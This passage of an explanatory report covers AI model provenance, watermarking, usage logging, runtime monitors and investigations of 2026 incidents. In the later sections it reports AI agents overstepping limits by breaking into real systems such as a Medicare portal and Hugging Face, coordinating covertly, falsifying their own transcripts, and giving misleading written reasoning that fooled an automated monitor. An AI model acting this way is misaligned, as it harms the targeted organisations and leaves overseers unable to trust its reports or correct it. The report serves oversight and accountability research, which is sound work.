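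Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 2-7B, and the p-values were negligible for all 69 related pairs. One descendant, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

Using the same training data didn't cause false alarms. The researchers trained two models on that data from different random weights, and the main test's p-values ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, well within the range expected by chance.

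This version fails if someone reorders the units after copying a model. Zhu and colleagues designed another version, which compares two sets of weights in the same layer that must be reordered together for the model to keep working. It has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, but its p-values for 141 pairs of independent models were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. It still detected that models were related after the researchers had retrained a layer from scratch.

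The second version also works on pruned models, from which a developer has removed layers or units. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Neither version can tell a parent from a sibling, because two fine-tuned copies of one model are also related to each other. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) presents a method meant to distinguish between unrelated models, models from the same series and models that share a base.

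### Natural fingerprints and merged models

A natural fingerprint is a pattern that training leaves in a model's weights without anyone planting it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how well one such fingerprint survived changes to GPT-2 models. A model's descendants should score close to 1.

| Change | Models tested | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
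| Merging in a small fine-tuned add-on | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruning 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |

These are small samples of a small model, but larger models give similar results. *SELF* (2025) tested six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2-7B and correctly linked all six to the original, including some that an earlier method missed.

Merged models have several parents, and a fingerprint can sometimes reveal the proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, read samples of a model's weights from fixed positions, which avoids downloading the whole file. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights. If $y$ is the merged model's sample, $x_0$ is the shared base model's, and $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the other candidates', then

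$$y - x_0 \approx \beta_1(x_1 - x_0) + \beta_2(x_2 - x_0) + \cdots$$

The program looks for the proportions $\beta_1, \beta_2, \ldots$ that fit best. It subtracts the base because the parents are nearly identical to it, and only their differences from it show how much each contributed. For one merged model with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The method works only if the real parents are among the candidates.

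Bin Adil and Aamir also tested their tool on 15 real models with documented parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where that parent was in the comparison set, and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. That is encouraging, but as with the text classifiers that flagged no human passages, the test is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. Unrelated models often correlate at 0.3 to 0.7, so the case for derivation depends on how rarely independent models exceed 0.9. A correlation isn't a p-value, and Bin Adil and Aamir report their own matches only as "statistically consistent with derivation".

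### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can also plant a mark before releasing a model, for example by training it to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. The owner can later test a suspect model by sending it the phrase, without access to its weights.

The standard test of such marks is whether they survive further training, according to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025). In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and on medical conversations. But the survey describes fine-tuning methods designed to erase planted marks while keeping the model useful, so a mark that survives ordinary training may not survive an attack.

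Merging is a greater threat to a model's identifying marks than quantization. *FPEdit* (2025) found that its marks survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization almost perfectly, but fewer survived as the researchers merged in a larger share of an unmarked model. One rival mark survived at every proportion they tried, but it relied on garbled text that is easy to notice, and it made the model less useful.

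If a model leaks, the owner may want to know who leaked it. Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on an employee of an early customer. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to give each customer a copy with a different code. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. A secret phrase changes which experts the model uses, and the pattern represents the customer's code.

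The owner trains one small add-on for each possible symbol at each position in a code, then combines the add-ons that match each customer's code. With eight positions and six symbols, 48 add-ons can produce $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, codes. The method uses only some of these, to make it harder for customers to hide their identities by averaging their copies together. In tests on five models, it identified the right customer up to 100% of the time from the weights and at least 98.8% of the time from the model's output probabilities.

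### Is an online service running the advertised model?

If the model's weights are public, a customer can run a trusted copy and send the same prompts to it and to the service. Because models sample their answers, the customer has to compare many replies. Suppose the trusted copy answers "grey" to a question about the weather 60% of the time. If the service does so only 30% of the time, about 40 replies from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% false positive rate. If the service's rate is 50%, the customer needs nearly 400 from each. Using many different prompts makes it more likely that some will reveal a large difference.

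In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared replies from 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models with replies from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the services produced a different mix of replies. In trials with known alterations, the median detection rate was 77% with an average of ten replies per prompt. A difference doesn't prove dishonesty, because the provider may have quantized the model or added a watermark. Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare against, so they can only look for changes over time or differences between providers.

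Token probabilities give more information per query, since the customer can compare them directly instead of estimating them from samples. Small differences in these probabilities are normal even with identical weights, because different chips round numbers differently.

Probabilities can also reveal a model's ancestry. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize the last examples in a training run slightly better than the first. The original developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and correlates these probabilities with the order of the texts in training. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, there is no reason to expect a correlation for an independent model.

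The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The effect on any one text is small, so the test needs many texts. By the usual approximation, reaching that p-value takes about 3,000 texts if the correlation is 0.1 and about 79,000 if it is 0.02. The test also requires the original training order, which few outsiders have.

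This test measures something different from the comparison of replies. A positive result can't rule out that the provider altered the model, because a quantized or fine-tuned version of the advertised model would still show the correlation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues can also test text whose author won't give access to the model, such as the posts of a suspected bot. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the model's training several times with the training data in a different order.

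### Proving which weights produced an answer

A customer may want proof that the stated model wrote a particular answer. Anyone with that model's weights can run the prompt and answer through it and read off the probability of each token. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once. If the model gives many of the tokens almost no probability, a different model probably wrote the answer. A close variant, such as a quantized copy, is much harder to rule out from one answer.

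An auditor can check a random sample of a provider's answers instead of all of them. If the provider used a smaller model for 5% of its answers, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one answer from that model, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

If the weights are private, the provider could use secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, as when verifying training. The proofs are slow, and zkLLMPoT needed up to about two minutes for the main parts of one test. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for every message in a conversation.

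### Training on another model's answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training a new model on the original's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*).

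In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

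Anthropic's figures for Alibaba average about 1,160 exchanges per account, or 13 a day if spread over three months. A busy programmer could send that many. The accusation therefore depends on evidence that the accounts were fake and run together for Alibaba, which the totals don't provide. Even a complete log of the exchanges would show only that someone collected the answers, not that a company trained a model on them.

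Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after US agencies issued a joint warning in September, China's commerce ministry called their claims groundless and accused the United States of a double standard. The fact that distillation is common doesn't answer the allegation about fake accounts.

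Some independent researchers were also sceptical when US officials accused Moonshot of "IP theft" over its Kimi K3 model in July. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Examining the accused model's weights wouldn't settle whether it was distilled from another model, because a distilled model can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a distilled model as independent of the model it learned from.

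Similar answers are also weak evidence that one model descends from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. A model may also have picked up another chatbot's phrases from public web pages.

A text watermark could provide better evidence, because a model trained on enough watermarked text can inherit the mark. Anthropic announced its watermark only in August 2026, after the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba. For those exchanges, the most direct evidence would be Alibaba's training data, if it contained long answers that matched Anthropic's logs word for word.

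## What is recorded and checked while a model is in use?

Even if a hospital knows which model it runs, it needs a log to find out what the model did on a particular afternoon. A person or an automated system has to check that log.

Suppose the hospital now uses an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other programs, known as tools. A doctor asks it to write a patient's discharge letter and send it to the patient's family doctor. A thorough log could record each step:

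1. The doctor makes the request. The log records who asked, when and in what words, along with the exact model version and the hospital's standing instructions to it.
2. The agent asks for the patient's file. The log records the tool, the details of the call and the permission that allowed it, which covers this one patient.
3. The tool returns the file. The log keeps the text or a hash of it.
4. A query to the drug database times out. The log records the error and the second attempt.
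5. The model writes the letter. The log keeps the draft and the score from any automatic check.
6. The doctor corrects a dose and approves the letter. The log keeps both versions, the doctor's name and the time.
7. The agent sends the letter, and the log keeps the mail program's confirmation.

If the dose turns out to be wrong, an investigator can use this log to check whether the mistake was already in the file, first appeared in the draft or came from the doctor's correction. The model's provider often holds the prompts and outputs, while the hospital holds the permissions, approvals and mail records. The investigator needs both sets of records and a shared identifier to match them.

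### Trace formats and tamper-evident logs

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing common names for these entries. Its basic record is a trace, which covers one task and consists of spans, one for each timed step. Every span identifies the step that started it, so a reader can rebuild the order of events. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single calls to a model, including calls that return a request to use a tool, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The full text of prompts and answers is optional because it may contain private data.

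Shared names let a hospital combine logs from several suppliers without translating each one. But the names may still change. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

An ordinary log doesn't show whether someone has edited it. A hash chain makes edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

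$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes the fourth entry, its hash no longer matches the one used in the fifth. An insider could recalculate every later hash, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. The chain still can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

### Rules and classifiers

The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as blocking any letter that a doctor hasn't approved. Rules need almost no computing power, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes coordinated abuse of Anthropic's Claude in formats that simple text matching would have missed.

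A classifier can recognise harmful content in wording that nobody listed in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair, one for prompts and one for answers, that Anthropic trained to block help with weapons of mass destruction. But an answer can look harmless without its prompt, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried a single classifier that checks the two together. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, but it needed 50% more computation.

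To save compute, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A lightweight one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

### Probes on a model's activations

The cheapest screening uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. The model has already done this work, so a small program called a probe can reuse the results. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

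$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learned from labelled examples. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

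One token can score high by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens. But in a very long prompt, an average over the whole text can hide a short harmful passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues solve this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) by using the highest score of any token or short stretch of text.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers, at the AI company Reflection AI, labelled separate passages instead of whole conversations, which helps the probe flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if the model refuses it.

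The table compares the published costs and error rates:

| System | Added cost | Flags in ordinary use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 23.7% more computing | An extra 0.38% of conversations refused | Tested on 5,000 Claude conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe plus classifier | 3.5% of the earlier pair's cost | 0.05% of requests | Guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
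| Kramár and colleagues, probe alone | Less than 1/10,000 of the cost of using a language model as classifier | Only a combined error score | Findings used for probes in Gemini |
| Alfano and colleagues, probe alone | 0.6% to 4.8% less output with 64 users | 0.56% of harmless coding sessions | Tested on recorded sessions |

The system in the second row would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model if the earlier pair's 23.7% overhead still applied. Its 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking anything. That rate includes justified flags, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower.

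The 0.6% figure for Alfano and colleagues understates how much computing the probe needs, because the researchers ran it on a fifth chip, added to the four that ran the model. Output per chip fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four chips, output fell by 4.8%.

Detection rates are harder to compare. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, while a classifier based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. At this setting, the probe also flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in a difficult test set. On isolated requests, the language-model classifiers did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare. An AI judge supplied the labels, and the test excluded passages with uncertain labels, which probably makes every system look more accurate.

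The evidence on how well monitoring stops determined attackers is mixed. In about 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness in the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no single method that worked on all eight test questions. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They tested for hacking, where harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work, and their probes check only prompts. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model and estimate that the probe would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers hadn't faced the probe, so they had no chance to work around it.

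### Ten million conversations

Even very low error rates create a lot of work at scale. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces this pile:

$$99 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 10{,}100$$

About 10,000 of the flagged conversations are innocent, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Reviewing every flagged conversation at five minutes each would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work.

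A second check can reduce the number of conversations sent to reviewers. If it keeps 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers receive about 94 harmful and 100 innocent conversations. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a second classifier may well flag the same innocent conversations as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did, which makes the probe and classifier a better combination.

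The production system refuses requests automatically, so users bear most of the burden. At the published rates, 550,000 of 10 million requests would go to the second classifier and 5,000 would be refused.

### Looking at accounts over time

A reviewer can also look for accounts with repeated flags. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each. If false flags fell at random, only about 94 innocent accounts would have two or more. Someone who misused the service 20 times would almost certainly be among the accounts flagged.

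But classifiers wrongly flag some kinds of harmless content more often than others. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged security-related programming questions, advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A security engineer could therefore be flagged every day for legitimate work.

Some abuse is visible only when activity is compared across accounts. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

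### Summaries of usage

Anthropic found that network with Clio, a system that summarises large numbers of conversations. For research on how people use Claude, it works as follows:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups similar answers and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
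4. Another check removes any summary that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or roughly $4,900 for 10 million. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic. It can't reliably find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns shared by many conversations.

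Safety investigations use a less private version of Clio. Staff turn off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people have access. In 2024, Anthropic didn't ban anyone automatically on the basis of Clio's groups alone.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations using the tool now called Anthropic Insights. The groups received only summaries and counts. If the summaries reveal violations of Claude's rules, Anthropic passes the combined data to its safety team.

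The summaries can exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will name a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to, even when nothing went wrong. Researchers should therefore allow the answer "nothing notable".

The privacy protections also have limits. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) recovered private medical facts from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that anything short of a formal privacy guarantee will be enough.

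### Where providers can't look

A provider can monitor only the traffic that passes through its own systems, and often only part of that:

- **Open-weight models.** The developer receives no prompts or outputs from copies on private machines, and the user can remove any monitor.
- **Divided tasks.** Someone can split a harmful project among several accounts or providers, so that each sees only an innocent-looking part.
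- **Zero-retention contracts.** Some business customers pay for a service that stores nothing. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such contracts from Clio.
- **Encrypted or local use.** A model on a phone may never contact the provider, and some services encrypt conversations so that the operator can't read them.

These gaps affect some methods more than others. A probe can work under a zero-retention contract because it scores each token during generation and doesn't need a stored copy. Reviewing accounts over months requires some stored record, even if it contains only scores and dates.

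### How long should a provider keep conversations?

An old conversation may be the only evidence of an incident, but it may also contain a user's medical history or a company's plans. The need to keep evidence conflicted with privacy in May 2025, when a US judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

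The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people uninvolved in the case. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant.

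Without stored outputs, the newspaper would have had to rely on answers to its own prompts, which don't show what ordinary users received. But a sample of conversations can be used to estimate how often users received a given kind of output, so this purpose didn't require keeping every conversation indefinitely.

A provider could keep flagged conversations for longer than others, or keep scores and hashes after deleting the text. The provider can later use a hash to confirm that a user's copy of a conversation is genuine, but not to discover misuse that nobody suspected at the time.

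### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also monitor how these systems perform after release and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

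Many of these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including employment, education and credit assessment. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The hospital's agent may fall outside both groups if it only drafts and sends letters.

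Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Neither law creates a general duty to log conversations.

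### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how long disclosure can take. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to parliament. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement.

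| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
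| 23 September | The prime minister announces the breach at the United Nations | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The stored records were detailed enough to show that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. If OpenAI had deleted the records after 30 days, this review would have come too late. Records of training runs usually contain much less private information than customers' chats, so the case for keeping them is stronger.

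OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. The portal's logs could provide an independent check if they recorded the agent's activity and the agent hadn't altered them.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before OpenAI's email. But such limits usually start when a company discovers an incident, so neither would have reduced the initial 54-day delay. Earlier detection would have required checking the agent's actions as they happened or soon afterwards.

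California's law probably wouldn't have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risks.

OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia now plans to require AI breaches to be reported and to create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The new rules would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since this agent was never a public product and lacked the safeguards that public products usually have.

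## What can monitoring records establish about a model's behaviour?

A complete log can show that the hospital's agent sent a letter with the wrong dose, but not why it chose that dose or whether it would make the same error again. The table lists five claims an investigator might want to make about a model, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Claim | Main record | What else the investigator needs |
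|---|---|---|
| What happened | Logs of actions and their results | Evidence that the logs are complete and unaltered |
| Which model did it | The model version stored with each action | A check that this version was really running |
| Whether it would happen again | The full transcript up to the decision | Access to the model, and many repeat runs |
| What the model represented internally | The model's activations | A tool that works on cases with a known answer |
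| Why it acted | Written reasoning, actions and activations | Experiments that change one possible cause at a time |

The best evidence of how much investigators can establish from monitoring records comes from three sets of incidents in 2026. In each, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test targeted real people or systems.

### Counting the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face during a hacking test. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a practice target, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be completed by the permitted route. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them found a way to exchange messages and began to cooperate.

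The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

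Reportedly, roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The first figure is in line with a text search for the board's address, which matched 1,196 transcripts. The second comes from the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked every transcript for attacks on Hugging Face or work that clearly supported them. It is less certain because it depends on a model's judgement of what counts as taking part.

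The investigators also tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Only one message could not be traced, which suggests that the transcripts include the agents that wrote at least about 95% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators think they saw a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

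This check was important because OpenAI's initial selection of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, at least 96 in all, or about 7%. All of these were obvious, small-scale tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

Identifying the models was easier because OpenAI knew which model had produced each transcript. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though a few may have run on others. A victim that sees only the requests reaching its servers would usually have to ask the provider which model was behind them.

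### Would it happen again?

A transcript of one incident shows that a model can do something, but not how often it would do it. To estimate the frequency, investigators can restore the transcript up to a decision, let the model continue from there many times and count the outcomes. They can also change one fact in the transcript and see whether the rate changes.

Anthropic used replays in its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one case, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. The model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from that moment, so the original outcome may have been lucky. It never backed off within ten steps when the researchers substituted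 a fictional company.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. In replays, more evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with the company's website (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on permission than on whether the target was real.

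According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test on 28 July. The technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to help with its attack. None of the attempts succeeded. These numbers don't give a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters.

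AISI could not yet say when the model had understood that its actions were real, and it called the evidence "a mixed picture", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

In replays like Anthropic's, the restored transcript may already contain bad behaviour, which the model may then continue. Anthropic therefore also built new scenarios, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The software that ran these scenarios was designed to provoke such actions, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only when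 they wrote that the environment was simulated, which it was, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real system.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is part of the computation, because the model uses it when choosing each later token. Writing down a subtotal, for example, can help the model finish a sum. But much of the computation never appears in the text.

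Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's model to calculate a dose and mentions their own guess. The model might write out arithmetic that arrives at the doctor's number, without mentioning that the guess influenced the answer. A reader could still see which formula the model used, but the arithmetic would be an incomplete account of why the model gave that answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions of "process" (which steps did the model take?) from questions of "influence" (why did it give this answer?). A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may do well on one and badly on the other.

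Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They add a hint to a question, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models are now old.

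*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six tests in which a monitor sees a model's reasoning but not its final answer. The monitor must predict, for example, whether a hint influenced the model, which theorems it applied, or whether it will falsely claim to have finished a task. The paper also measured how well each model could control its reasoning when instructed to. How control related to monitorability depended on the test and the kind of control, so a model's score on one test is a poor guide to how far a monitor can rely on its reasoning in general.

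The Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic examined shows that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

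Anthropic at first accepted the model's version. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and Claude's sincere belief that it was in a simulation. In September, the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

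The same reasoning also misled an automated monitor, an AI model that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the written reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions.

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating and about falsifying their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that also planned to manipulate their written reasoning, and found none. Anthropic's monitor flagged the internal research model's attack only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it, so a monitor limited to actions would have missed the attack.

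*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses an argument by Korbak and colleagues that developers are lucky to be able to monitor a model's chain of thought and could lose that ability. This could happen if training pressures a model to satisfy whatever monitors its reasoning, if the reasoning accidentally affects the model's grade, or if future models do more of their reasoning without text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into five conditions, such as the monitor catching the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. Developers could then find where monitoring first broke down by identifying the earliest condition that failed.

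Written reasoning is stronger evidence against a model than in its favour. If a model writes a plan to cheat and then carries it out, the plan is good evidence of what it was doing. If it writes that its target is simulated, despite strong signs to the contrary, an investigator shouldn't assume that it believed this. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, is a sensible precaution.

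Customers often can't examine a model's full reasoning themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives them only summaries of the reasoning and that some Anthropic models omit it by default.

### Looking inside the model

The probes that providers use to screen conversations can also serve as evidence about what a model represented internally, without depending on the model's own account. If a model's output describes a server as simulated while a probe for "this is real" gives a high score, the mismatch is worth investigating.

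It is hard to check whether the probe is right. People can label harmful requests by reading them, so researchers can test a probe for harmful requests on thousands of examples. Nobody has a similar collection of cases where a model is known to have represented its target as real while writing the opposite. Researchers can create substitutes, for example by instructing a model to lie, but the probe may learn to recognise the instruction or the style of an acted lie. High accuracy on these substitutes would therefore be weak evidence that the probe works on a real incident.

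A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the model's actions. For example, a model that argues that a server is simulated probably has to represent the possibility that the server is real, if only to reject it. A more convincing test would alter the representation and check whether the model's actions change.

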